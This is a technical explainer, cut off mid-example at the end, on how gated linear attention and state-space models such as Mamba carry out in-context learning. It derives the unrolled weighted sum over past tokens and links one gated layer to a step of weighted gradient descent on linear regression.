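# In-context learning in state-space models and linear RNNs: gated linear attention as a weighted sum over past tokens

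## Background: learning from examples in the prompt, and layers with a fixed-size memory

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a trained model to perform a new task from examples in its input, with no change to the model's parameters. Given the text "sea → mer, bread → pain, milk →", a capable language model will continue with "lait". The text contains no instruction to translate into French, so only the two example pairs indicate the task. Most of the theory of ICL concerns the transformer, whose attention layers keep every earlier token available for comparison.

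State-space models and linear recurrent neural networks (linear RNNs) process a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a state, a block of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The examples in a prompt can affect the answer only through that state, and in most recent designs a gate shrinks the state at every step. Theorists can analyze quite exactly how much each example then counts in the answer, because these layers are closely related to attention.

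### Linear regression as a test task

Theorists study in-context learning with linear regression because they can write down the distribution of possible tasks and the best possible answer, which nobody can do for translation. The prompt holds $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where the input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and the label is $y_i = \beta^\top x_i$, perhaps plus noise. A further input $x$ follows without its label, which the model must predict. The vector $\beta$ defines the task and is drawn afresh for every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs rather than store it in its parameters.

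Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, use what has become the standard encoding, with $n+1$ tokens of $d+1$ coordinates each:

$$z_i = (x_i, y_i) \ \text{ for } i \le n, \qquad z_{n+1} = (x, 0).$$

The last one is the query token, and its zero fills the place of the missing label. Training minimises the squared error averaged over random prompts,

$$\mathcal{L}(F) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - F(Z))^2\big],$$

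where $Z$ is the whole prompt, $F(Z)$ the model's prediction and $y$ the true label of $x$. The average runs over tasks as well as inputs, usually with Gaussian distributions for both.

A small example used below has $d = 2$ and two noiseless pairs, $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to -1$. These pairs determine $\beta = (2,-1)$, so the correct answer for the query $(3,1)$ is 5.

### From softmax attention to a running state

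An attention layer computes three linear projections of every token: a key $k_i$, which other tokens match against, a query $q_i$, which expresses what the token looks for, and a value $v_i$, which is what it contributes. Softmax attention, the kind in ordinary transformers, outputs at position $t$

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^\top k_i)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys align with the current query. The model compares each new token with all earlier ones, so it must store every past key and value. Memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, and total computation grows with its square.

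Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a dot product $\phi(q)^\top \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed function of the vector. Later designers often dropped both $\phi$ and the denominator, a simplification that works well in practice according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*. What remains is linear attention:

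$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t.$$

The second equality only moves the brackets, but it changes how the layer can run. With the exponential in the way, $q_t$ cannot come out of the sum. Without it, the sum in brackets no longer involves the query at all, and the layer can keep it as a matrix $S_t$ and update it token by token, starting from $S_0 = 0$:

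$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

Each write adds one outer product, the matrix of all products between a coordinate of $v_t$ and a coordinate of $k_t$. Each read is one multiplication by the query. The recurrence gives exactly the same outputs as the attention formula. (Yang and colleagues treat tokens as rows where the formulas here use columns, so their state is the transpose of this one.)

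A layer runs parallel copies of the mechanism, called heads. With keys and values of 128 coordinates each, the state of one head has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. A softmax head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache exceeds the size of that state after 64 tokens and keeps growing.

As Katharopoulos and colleagues point out, the exponential in softmax attention corresponds to a $\phi$ with infinitely many dimensions, so linear attention with a finite state cannot reproduce softmax attention exactly. In language modelling, plain linear attention has generally done worse than softmax attention, often by a wide margin.

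### What a gate adds

One suspected reason for the gap is that plain linear attention never forgets. Every outer product stays in the state at full strength, including those from a passage that stopped mattering thousands of tokens ago. A gate multiplies the old state by a factor, usually between 0 and 1, before the new token goes in:

$$S_t = G_t \odot S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Setting all entries of $G_t$ to 1 recovers linear attention. The family as a whole goes by the name gated linear attention (GLA), which is also the name of the particular architecture that Yang and colleagues built.

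The simplest decay factor is a constant. In RetNet, which Sun, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Retentive Network* (2023), each head has one fixed factor $\gamma$. The default for the head with the fastest decay is $1 - 2^{-5}$, about 0.97, which leaves roughly 4% of a token's contribution after 100 further steps, regardless of which tokens appear in those steps.

State-space models use nearly the same recurrence, but derive it from a differential equation. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) presents S4, which converts the equation into the update $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t$ with output $C h_t$, where $u_t$ is the input and $h_t$ the state. Here $B$ acts as the key in attention, $C$ as the query and $A$ as the gate, except that S4 uses the same three matrices at every step. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presents H3, which adds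 multiplications by query, key and value projections in imitation of linear attention, but its $A$ matrices still do not depend on the input.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that this was the central weakness, and used a task named selective copying to show it. The model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among filler. A fixed recurrence can keep track of time but cannot treat a token differently because of what it is. In the plainest architecture they tried, accuracy was 18.3% with an S4 layer and 97.0% after they made the layer selective, meaning that its parameters became functions of the current token. The change covered the write and the read as well as the gate, so the gate alone cannot take all the credit, though Gu and Dao do consider the step size $\Delta$, which sets both the gate and the strength of the write, the main source of the improvement.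 In the one-dimensional case their layer reduces to

$$h_t = (1 - s_t)\,h_{t-1} + s_t u_t,$$

with $s_t$ between 0 and 1 and computed from the token. The gate here is $1 - s_t$. When $s_t$ is near 0 the layer skips the token and preserves its state, and when $s_t$ is near 1 it wipes the state and starts again, which is useful at the boundary between two unrelated documents.

The benefit also appears on real text, at least at moderate scale. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text. RetNet, which uses a fixed decay, reached 18.64, while GLA, which uses token-dependent gates, reached 17.22. Mamba reached 17.06 and a strong transformer reached 16.85.

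Designers then had to decide how finely the gate should act, a choice that depended as much on hardware as on modelling. Mamba computes a separate factor for every entry of the state. This is the most flexible option, but it can't use the matrix-multiplication units that make modern chips fast, which limits the size of the state. Mamba-2, introduced by Dao and Gu (2024) in *Transformers are SSMs*, uses a single scalar gate per head. It is slightly less expressive than Mamba, but its core layer is 2 to 8 times faster and allows a state at least 8 times larger. GLA falls between the two, using a vector gate with one value for each coordinate of the key.

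RWKV appears twice in the table because its gate changed between versions. The first version, from *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023), has a recurrence that Gu and Dao class as fixed. RWKV-6, from *Eagle and Finch* (2024), has a vector gate that depends on the token.

| Architecture | Year | Kind of gate | What multiplies the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 2021 | fixed | a learned matrix, the same at every step |
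| H3 | 2022 | fixed | a shift matrix in one recurrence, a learned diagonal matrix in the next |
| RetNet | 2023 | fixed | one constant per head |
| RWKV, first version | 2023 | fixed | an exponential decay that ignores the token |
| Mamba | 2023 | one value per state entry | factors computed from the token |
| GLA | 2023 | vector | one factor per key coordinate, computed from the token |
| RWKV-6 | 2024 | vector | one factor per key coordinate, computed from the token |
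| Mamba-2 | 2024 | scalar | one factor per head, computed from the token |

### Gated layers in the models of 2026

Large language models rarely rely only on layers with a fixed-size memory, because such a memory is weak at retrieving one particular item from a long context. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi et al., 2026) observes that recent models with recurrent layers still keep some self-attention for this retrieval. The usual design interleaves several layers that need less compute with a smaller number of full-attention layers (*Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report*, 2026).

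Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 60 layers in fifteen identical groups, each with three layers of Gated DeltaNet and one of gated attention, according to Qwen's model card. The proportion is almost the same in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) announced in July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use a recurrent design named Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use attention over the whole context. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which *HydraHead* (2026) cites, combines Mamba layers with transformer layers.

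Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention differ from the equation for $S_t$ above because they add the delta rule, which first subtracts what the state already returns for the current key and then writes the new value. Theorems about plain gated linear attention therefore apply directly to Mamba-2 but only partly to the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

The recurrent layers in a hybrid can help with retrieval as well as adding depth with little compute. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced a circuit in hybrid language models in which linear-attention layers carry the target of a search in their state and construct the query, and a softmax layer then performs the lookup.

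### One trained layer, one step of gradient descent

The theory of gated layers grew out of a result about ungated layers, which starts from a similarity between linear learning methods and attention. *State-Space Models and Linear Transformers* (2024), a lecture chapter from the University of Notre Dame, explains this similarity well. Many linear learning methods produce a weight vector that is a weighted sum of the training examples, and attention produces a weighted sum of the tokens in its input. If the tokens are training examples, the two sums can be equal.

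Suppose someone wants to fit $\beta$ to the pairs in the prompt by gradient descent on the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - \beta^\top x_i)^2$, starting from $\beta = 0$. The gradient at zero is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, and this becomes $-X^\top y$. One step, with the gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix $P$ (the preconditioner, which generalises the step size), gives the estimate $\hat\beta = P X^\top y$ and the prediction

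$$\hat y = x^\top P X^\top y.$$

A single layer of linear attention can compute exactly this. Let each token's key be its input $x_i$, its value be its label $y_i$, and the last token's query vector be $P^\top x$. Each write then adds $y_i x_i^\top$ to one row of the state, so after $n$ examples that row holds $X^\top y$. The query token adds nothing because its label is zero. Reading the state with $P^\top x$ produces $\hat y$.

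In the small instance above, $X$ is the identity matrix and $X^\top y = (2,-1)$. With $P$ also the identity, the prediction for $(3,1)$ is $3\cdot 2 + 1\cdot(-1) = 5$, which is correct. But if the first pair occurs twice in the prompt, $X^\top y$ becomes $(4,-1)$ and the prediction rises to 11. Least squares would correct for the repetition by multiplying $X^\top y$ by $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, which depends on the prompt. The layer uses the same $P$ for every prompt, so the best $P$ is a compromise between prompts.

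Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023), gave weights with which linear attention performs the gradient step, and presented experiments suggesting that training finds such solutions. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that a setting of this kind is a global minimum of the training loss. For noiseless labels, standard Gaussian tasks and Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, their optimal $P$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$. Where $\Sigma$ has eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, $P$ has

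$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\lambda_j + \sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With many examples, this step size approaches $1/(n\lambda_j)$, which is what least squares would use on average. With few examples, the sum over all eigenvalues makes the step smaller, which is a form of regularisation. Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that gradient descent on the layer's parameters converges to this optimum. This slow descent, which trains the layer, is separate from the single descent step that the trained layer carries out on each prompt.

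One step still leaves a substantial error. For inputs with identity covariance, the formula gives $P = I/(n+d+1)$, and it follows that the expected squared error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ times the error from always answering zero. With $d = 5$ and $n = 20$, that ratio is about 23%. Least squares would solve the same noiseless problem perfectly from five independent pairs. Stacking layers helps, since Ahn and colleagues also showed that $L$ layers can carry out $L$ such steps.

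Written out example by example, the one-layer prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x^\top P x_i)\, y_i.$$

The factor in brackets measures how similar $x_i$ is to the query input. Shuffling the examples leaves the prediction unchanged, and the underlying squared loss gives every example a weight of one. This is sensible when all the pairs come from the same $\beta$. Gating makes an example's weight depend on its position, because every gate that follows an example multiplies that example's contribution.

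## How to unroll a gated layer into a weighted sum

Substituting the recurrence into itself shows exactly how later gates act on an earlier example. Take a layer with a scalar gate that starts from an empty state:

$$S_t = g_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The first three states are

$$\begin{aligned}
S_1 &= v_1 k_1^\top,\\
S_2 &= g_2\, v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top,\\
S_3 &= g_2 g_3\, v_1 k_1^\top + g_3\, v_2 k_2^\top + v_3 k_3^\top.
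\end{aligned}$$

The pattern for any $t$ is

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (g_{i+1} g_{i+2} \cdots g_t)\, v_i k_i^\top,$$

where the product for $i=t$ is empty and equals 1. If this holds at step $t$, multiplying by $g_{t+1}$ appends one factor to every product and the new write supplies the term for $i=t+1$, so it holds at the next step too. Reading the state with $q_t$ gives

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (g_{i+1} \cdots g_t)\,(k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i.$$

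So two numbers multiply the value of each past token. One is the match $k_i^\top q_t$ between its key and the current query, as in ungated linear attention. The other is the cumulative gate $g_{i:t} = g_{i+1}\cdots g_t$, which depends on the tokens after $i$ and not on token $i$ itself.

Token $j$'s gate rescales every token before $j$ but not $j$ itself, because it acts on the old state before the layer writes token $j$. Li and colleagues identify this as the crucial feature of the weighting. In this plain form, a layer can't use the gate to reduce the contribution of the example it is currently reading. It can only make the example's key or value small, or let later tokens erase it. The first gate has no effect because the state is still empty. In the regression prompt, the query token's gate scales all the examples equally, so it changes the size of the prediction but not the examples'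 relative weights.

### A worked example

Suppose tokens 2 to 5 have gates 0.9, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the layer reads its state at token 5.

| Token | Its own gate | Gates that follow it | Cumulative gate at token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no effect | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 × 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.8 | none | 1 |

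The gate of 0.5 at token 3 halves the weights of tokens 1 and 2. Tokens 3 and 4 have equal weights because token 4's gate leaves the earlier weights unchanged. If token 3's gate were 0 instead, tokens 1 and 2 would have weights of exactly 0 and no later gate could restore them, while tokens 3 and 4 would still have weights of 0.80.

A zero gate can correct the error caused by the duplicate pair in the regression example. With the pair $(1,0)\to 2$ twice and then $(0,1)\to -1$, the ungated layer predicted 11 for the query $(3,1)$ instead of 5. If the gate is 0 at any token that holds $(1,0)\to 2$ and 1 at all other tokens, the second copy erases the first, the weights are 0, 1, 1, and the prediction is 5. But if the other pair comes between the two copies, the same gate gives weights 0, 0, 1 and a prediction of 6. A scalar gate acts on the whole past at once, so the second copy erases the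 useful pair along with the duplicate.

### The same sum as a masked matrix product

Stack the queries, keys and values of all $T$ tokens as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The outputs for the whole sequence are then

$$O = (L \odot QK^\top)V, \qquad L_{ti} = \begin{cases} g_{i+1}\cdots g_t & t \ge i,\\ 0 & t < i.\end{cases}$$

$QK^\top$ holds every match, and the mask $L$ holds every cumulative gate. The zeros above the diagonal stop a token from using later ones. For the five tokens above,

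$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.45 & 0.5 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.45 & 0.5 & 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0.36 & 0.4 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When all gates equal 1, $L$ is the ordinary causal mask of linear attention. When the gate is a constant $\gamma$, the entries of $L$ are $\gamma^{t-i}$, and $L$ is RetNet's mask.

Dao and Gu call the equivalence of the two forms state space duality. The recurrence takes time proportional to $T$ but runs step by step. The matrix form takes time proportional to $T^2$, but most of that time goes to large matrix multiplications, which modern chips do fastest. Their training algorithm for Mamba-2 cuts the sequence into blocks, uses the matrix form inside each block and passes a state from one block to the next.

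The $T(T-1)/2$ entries below the diagonal come from only $T-1$ gates, so they can't vary freely. For $i<j\le t$ the products split as $g_{i:t} = g_{i:j}\, g_{j:t}$. The ratio between the cumulative gates of tokens $i$ and $j$ is therefore $g_{i:j}$ at every position $t \ge j$, unless a later zero gate has made both zero. In the last three rows above, for example, the first entry is 0.9 times the second. Because the gates fix this ratio, only the match can reverse the ranking of two old tokens from one query to the next.

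A fixed-size state requires some restriction of this kind. Dao and Gu prove that if masked attention can run as a recurrence of bounded order, its mask must be semiseparable, meaning that every block on or below the diagonal has bounded rank. For the scalar-gate mask, that rank is 1.

The mask also makes the layer sensitive to the order of earlier tokens. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Demystify Mamba in Vision* that ungated linear attention lacks this sensitivity. Dao and Gu describe $L$ as a replacement for the positional embeddings of transformers, with distances that depend on the data.

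In code, it's better to add logarithms than to multiply gates. Let $a_t = \log g_1 + \cdots + \log g_t$. Then, as long as no gate is exactly zero,

$$L_{ti} = \exp(a_t - a_i).$$

Subtracting running sums of log gates and exponentiating the difference avoids the underflow that can occur when the running product of all gates at $t$ is divided by its value at $i$. With a gate of 0.9, the running product after 1,000 tokens is about $2\times10^{-46}$, which single precision rounds to zero. The division then gives 0/0 even for two neighbouring tokens, whose true ratio is 0.9, while the difference of their log sums is about $-0.105$. Dao and Gu's published listing uses the log method inside blocks of 64 tokens by default. It takes log gates as input, forms their running sums, subtracts them in pairs, sets the entries above the diagonal to $-\infty$ and exponentiates. Mamba-2 never needs to take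 a logarithm because it computes its gates as exponentials, so the exponents are already the log gates.

### Mamba-2: one number for forgetting and writing

Mamba-2 keeps the state-space notation, with $B_t$ as the key and $C_t$ as the query, and its value is $x_t$. For one coordinate of the value, the update that Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *Mamba-3* amounts to

$$h_t = g_t h_{t-1} + (\Delta_t x_t)\,B_t, \qquad g_t = e^{A\Delta_t}.$$

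The layer computes the positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the token, while $A$ is a learned negative number, fixed for each head. The output is $y_t = h_t^\top C_t$. The write carries a factor $\Delta_t$, which the plain recurrence lacked. Unrolling as before gives

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Delta_i\; e^{A(\Delta_{i+1}+\cdots+\Delta_t)}\;(B_i^\top C_t)\, x_i.$$

Each token's step size sets how much time passes at that token. A token's contribution decays with the total time since the layer wrote it, so a larger step at a later token shrinks that contribution more.

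The same $\Delta_t$ therefore sets both how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the current token is written. With $A=-1$, a step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and writes at strength 0.1, while a step of 2 keeps 14% and writes at strength 2. Solving for the step gives $\Delta_t = -\log g_t/|A|$, so within one head the gate determines the write strength. A token that causes little decay is also written weakly, unless its key or value is large enough to compensate. This relation can differ between heads because it depends on $A$. With $A=-0.1$, the same step of 2 keeps 82%. Plain linear attention is the limit in which $A$ goes to zero while the steps stay at 1.

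In the standard Mamba-2 block, all heads share one set of keys and queries, so the match between two tokens is the same in every head. The heads differ only in their values, gates and write strengths.

Mamba-3 changes the write. Each step adds a share $\lambda_t$ of the current token and a share $1-\lambda_t$ of the previous one, with $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 and computed from the data:

$$h_t = g_t\big(h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\Delta_t\, x_{t-1}B_{t-1}\big) + \lambda_t\Delta_t\, x_tB_t.$$

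Token $i$ now enters twice, at steps $i$ and $i+1$. Collecting the two terms gives it the same cumulative gate as before, times a write strength of $\lambda_i\Delta_i + (1-\lambda_{i+1})\Delta_{i+1}$. The next token thus has a say in how strongly token $i$ counts, and it can raise that strength as well as lower it. (Mamba-3 also rotates keys and queries by angles that depend on the data, which changes the match.)

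### Mamba with $A=-1$: weights that add up to one

In the original Mamba, the step size is $\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(u_t) = \log(1+e^{u_t})$, where $u_t$ now stands for a score that a linear map computes from the token. For a state with one coordinate, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the gate simplifies:

$$g_t = e^{-\mathrm{softplus}(u_t)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{u_t}} = 1-\sigma(u_t), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

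The write follows from the differential equation behind the layer, $h' = -h + x$. Holding the input constant for a time $\Delta_t$ (the zero-order hold) and solving exactly gives $h_t = e^{-\Delta_t}h_{t-1} + (1-e^{-\Delta_t})x_t$. The write strength is thus $1-g_t = \sigma(u_t)$, which recovers the gated recurrence that Gu and Dao state as a theorem. In the unrolled sum, token $i$ has weight

$$w_{i,t} = \sigma(u_i)\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}\big(1-\sigma(u_j)\big).$$

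*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to analyse a whole one-layer model. When all diagonal entries of $A$ equal $-1$, the model's prediction is a sum over examples, where each term is the product of the example's label, its linear-attention match with the query, and this weight. Setting all the weights to 1 turns the Mamba model into a linear transformer, so the paper can compare the two on the same task.

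The weights have a property that the plain cumulative gates lack. Write $s_j$ for $\sigma(u_j)$. Because $s_i = 1-(1-s_i)$, each weight is a difference of two products,

$$w_{i,t} = \prod_{j>i}(1-s_j) - \prod_{j\ge i}(1-s_j),$$

and when these are added up everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{i,t} + \prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-s_j) = 1.$$

The leftover product multiplies the initial state, which is zero in practice. With three tokens and $s=0.5$ throughout, the token weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the leftover is 0.125.

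Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, use the same averaging for any decay rate $|A|$ and any $B_t$. Each coordinate of the state moves part of the way from its old value towards a target, $B_t x_t/|A|$. If these targets never exceed $M$ in size, neither does a state that starts at zero, however long the sequence. Their theorem also shows that small errors in the gates don't compound over a long product. If two runs start from the same state with the same targets, and their step sizes never differ by more than a factor of 1.1, the two states stay within $0.2M$ of each other at every length.

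Unfortunately, the released code does something slightly different. Gu and Dao's paper gives the zero-order hold, but both *Mamba-3* and *TIDES* (2026) note that the implementation writes with $\Delta_t B_t$. Lahoti and colleagues show that this is a legitimate but cruder approximation to the same differential equation. Compared with the exact write, it is too large by a factor of

$$\frac{|A|\Delta_t}{1-e^{-|A|\Delta_t}}.$$

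For $A=-1$ this factor is 1.05 at a step of 0.1 and 2.3 at a step of 2. Initial step sizes lie between 0.001 and 0.1, so the discrepancy starts small for that entry. But Mamba initialises the entries of $A$ at $-1, -2, -3$ and so on, and for an entry at $-10$ the factor can be 1.58 at initialisation. The weights no longer sum to one. In the example with three equal tokens, they add up to 1.21 rather than 0.875. A proof that relies on the averaging property applies to the layer in the paper, but a separate argument is needed for the code. Humphries and Midgley give one only for step sizes with an upper limit.

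### One weight per coordinate

With a vector gate, each coordinate $c$ of the key has its own factor $g_{t,c}$ and its own column of the state. The columns evolve separately, so the derivation goes through column by column:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \sum_{c} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} g_{j,c}\Big) k_{i,c}\, q_{t,c}.$$

The cumulative gate is now inside the dot product, so a token's contribution no longer splits into a match and a single weight. Suppose a token has key $(1,1)$ and the next gate is $(0.9, 0.1)$. The token keeps 90% of its original strength for a query $(1,0)$ but only 10% for a query $(0,1)$. A scalar gate would reduce both by the same factor. In the regression setting, Li and colleagues collect the per-coordinate factors in a matrix with one row per example and one column per coordinate.

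The weights depend on which side of the state the gate acts on. If the gate's factors run along the coordinates of the value rather than the key, each output coordinate has its own scalar gate, and a prediction read from a single coordinate involves only one weight per example. Li and colleagues count that case as scalar gating when they read the prediction this way. The labels "key side" and "rows" can mislead, since authors who store the transposed state gate the rows where others gate the columns.

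Mamba has a separate gate for every state entry. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) writes the unrolled result as one weight matrix per channel. Even a Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers and a width of 1,024, which makes too many matrices to inspect by hand.

### Where the formula and a real model differ

The most common mistake when moving between papers is an index error. Dao and Gu's notation for a product of gates leaves out the earlier token's own gate, as this section does, but Lahoti and colleagues' notation includes the gates at both ends. Someone who copies a formula from one paper and the definition from the other will give tokens 2, 3 and 4 the weights 0.36, 0.40 and 0.80, each of which belongs to the token before. The error is worse at a document boundary, where a gate of zero would delete the first token of the new document as well as the old tokens.

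The write strength $\Delta_t$ can also cause confusion. Dao and Gu fold it into $B_t$, so it doesn't appear in their mask. Lahoti and colleagues keep it separate and multiply the mask by a diagonal matrix of write strengths. Both formulas describe the same layer, but someone who reads only the first could conclude that the gate alone weights the tokens. Han and colleagues use clearer names, calling $\Delta_t$ the input gate and $e^{\Delta_t A}$ the forget gate. In their experiments on images, the forget gate and the block layout were the two main reasons for Mamba's advantage over linear attention. The input gate mattered less, though these results may not carry over to text.

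The output is linear in the values once the gates, keys and queries are fixed, but all four depend on the tokens, so the output is not linear in the tokens. Even without gates, doubling every token multiplies the output by eight, since keys, queries and values each double. If the gates depend on the whole token, changing one label $y_j$ changes that example's own term and the weights of all earlier examples.

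Finally, the sum describes only the recurrence in a Mamba block. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the last few, and a SiLU activation (a smooth nonlinear function) follows. "Token $i$" in the formula is therefore already a mix of token $i$ and the few tokens before it. Pitorro and Treviso explain that one can't separate this mix exactly into contributions from each token, because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. When they removed the activation and retrained the model, the decomposition became exact and task performance held up. Mamba-3 drops the short convolution.

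After the recurrence, the layer adds the current token directly through a skip connection, applies an output gate, normalises the result in Mamba-2, and applies a final projection. Many other architectures, and most hybrids, add a multilayer perceptron (MLP) after that. Unlike $g_t$, the output gate multiplies the finished sum at position $t$, so within any one coordinate it scales all past tokens equally. In Gu and Dao's selective-copying test, a fixed S4 recurrence inside the full Mamba block, including the output gate, reached 56.4% accuracy, while the selective layer without an output gate reached 97.0%.

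### Older tokens can't outweigh newer ones through the gate alone

If every gate lies between 0 and 1 and there is no write factor, then

$$g_{i:t} = g_{i+1}\, g_{i+1:t} \le g_{i+1:t}.$$

Each step back to an older token multiplies the cumulative gate by another factor of at most 1, so cumulative gates never decrease from older to newer tokens. If the most useful example comes first in the prompt, a scalar gate can't give it more weight than the later examples, and at best can weight them all equally. Li and colleagues build this ordering into their theorem on what scalar gates can achieve.

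If we can choose the gates freely, the ordering is the only restriction on the weights. We can get any positive weights $\omega_1 \le \omega_2 \le \cdots \le \omega_n \le 1$ by setting $g_{i+1} = \omega_i/\omega_{i+1}$ for the examples and $g_{n+1} = \omega_n$ for the query token. A trained layer has less freedom because it computes each gate from the token itself. Two identical tokens have identical gates wherever they appear, which is why the layer gave the right result for the duplicated prompt above in one order and the wrong result in the other.

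The constraint concerns the cumulative gate, not the whole contribution. An older token can still count for more if its key matches the query better, and a write factor removes the ordering even from the weights. In the Mamba form with $A=-1$, token $i$ outweighs token $i+1$ whenever

$$s_i(1-s_{i+1}) > s_{i+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s_{i+1} < \frac{s_i}{1+s_i}.$$

With $s_i=0.5$, the next token gets a smaller weight than token $i$ if $s_{i+1}$ is below a third. Any non-negative weights that sum to less than 1 are possible. To give three tokens the decreasing weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, we can work backwards from the newest token. This gives $s_3 = 0.1$, then $s_2 = 0.3/0.9 \approx 0.33$, then $s_1 = 0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. So a theorem about plain gated linear attention may rule out a weighting that a selective state-space model can produce.

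A vector gate obeys the constraint separately in each coordinate, which gives another way to weight an older token above a newer one. Suppose the older token has key $(1,0)$, the newer one has key $(0,1)$, and the gates from then on preserve the first coordinate and together shrink the second to a tenth. A query $(1,1)$ then gives the older token weight 1 and the newer one weight 0.1. This works only if the two tokens occupy different coordinates of the key.

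## How to read the weighted sum as a learning algorithm

When the tokens hold regression examples, the cumulative gates become the weights of a weighted regression. Each example token is $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and the query token is $(x, 0)$. To keep inputs and labels apart, Li and colleagues use projection matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W_k = \begin{pmatrix} P_k & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_q = \begin{pmatrix} P_q & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

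$P_k$ and $P_q$ are free $d \times d$ matrices. Multiplying the tokens by the transposes of the three projections gives

$$k_i = (P_k^\top x_i,\, 0), \qquad q_{n+1} = (P_q^\top x,\, 0), \qquad v_i = (0,\, y_i).$$

Keys and queries depend only on inputs, and values only on labels, so the outer product $v_i k_i^\top$ is zero outside its last row, which holds $y_i x_i^\top P_k$. The layer uses only $d$ of the $(d+1)^2$ entries in its state. As in the ungated layer, the query token adds nothing to the state.

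The prediction is the last coordinate of the output at the query token. With a scalar gate, the unrolled sum becomes

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\,(x_i^\top P_k P_q^\top x)\, y_i, \qquad \omega_i = g_{i+1} g_{i+2}\cdots g_{n+1}.$$

Writing $P = P_q P_k^\top$ and collecting the cumulative gates in a vector $\omega$ turns this into

$$\hat y = x^\top P X^\top (\omega \odot y).$$

The only difference from the ungated formula is that each label now carries a weight.

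### One gradient step on a weighted loss

Suppose someone wants to fit $\beta$ by minimising the weighted squared loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\,(y_i - \beta^\top x_i)^2.$$

The gradient of the weighted squared loss at $\beta = 0$ is $-2X^\top(\omega \odot y)$. One gradient step from zero, with step size ½ and preconditioner $P$, gives $\hat\beta = P X^\top(\omega\odot y)$, and $x^\top\hat\beta$ equals the layer's prediction. This is called weighted preconditioned gradient descent (WPGD). The equality is the scalar case of Theorem 1 in *Gating is Weighting*, and it holds for every prompt, regardless of the data distribution.

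In ordinary weighted regression, the analyst usually chooses the weights beforehand, for instance to give noisier measurements less influence. Here the layer computes the weights from the tokens, so the loss changes from prompt to prompt. The prediction depends on $P$ and $\omega$ only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged. The query token's gate acts as a step size that depends on the query.

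For a single layer, the squared loss is partly a choice of interpretation. At $\beta = 0$ the residual $y_i - \beta^\top x_i$ equals the label, so the step doesn't compare predictions with labels. The loss $-2\sum_i \omega_i y_i \beta^\top x_i$ has the same gradient at that point, although it measures negative correlation and has no error term. Gradient descent on the two losses gives different updates only from the second step onwards.

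The five-token example, with gates of 0.9, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 for tokens 2 to 5, illustrates the weighting. Let tokens 1 to 4 hold one-dimensional examples and token 5 hold the query.
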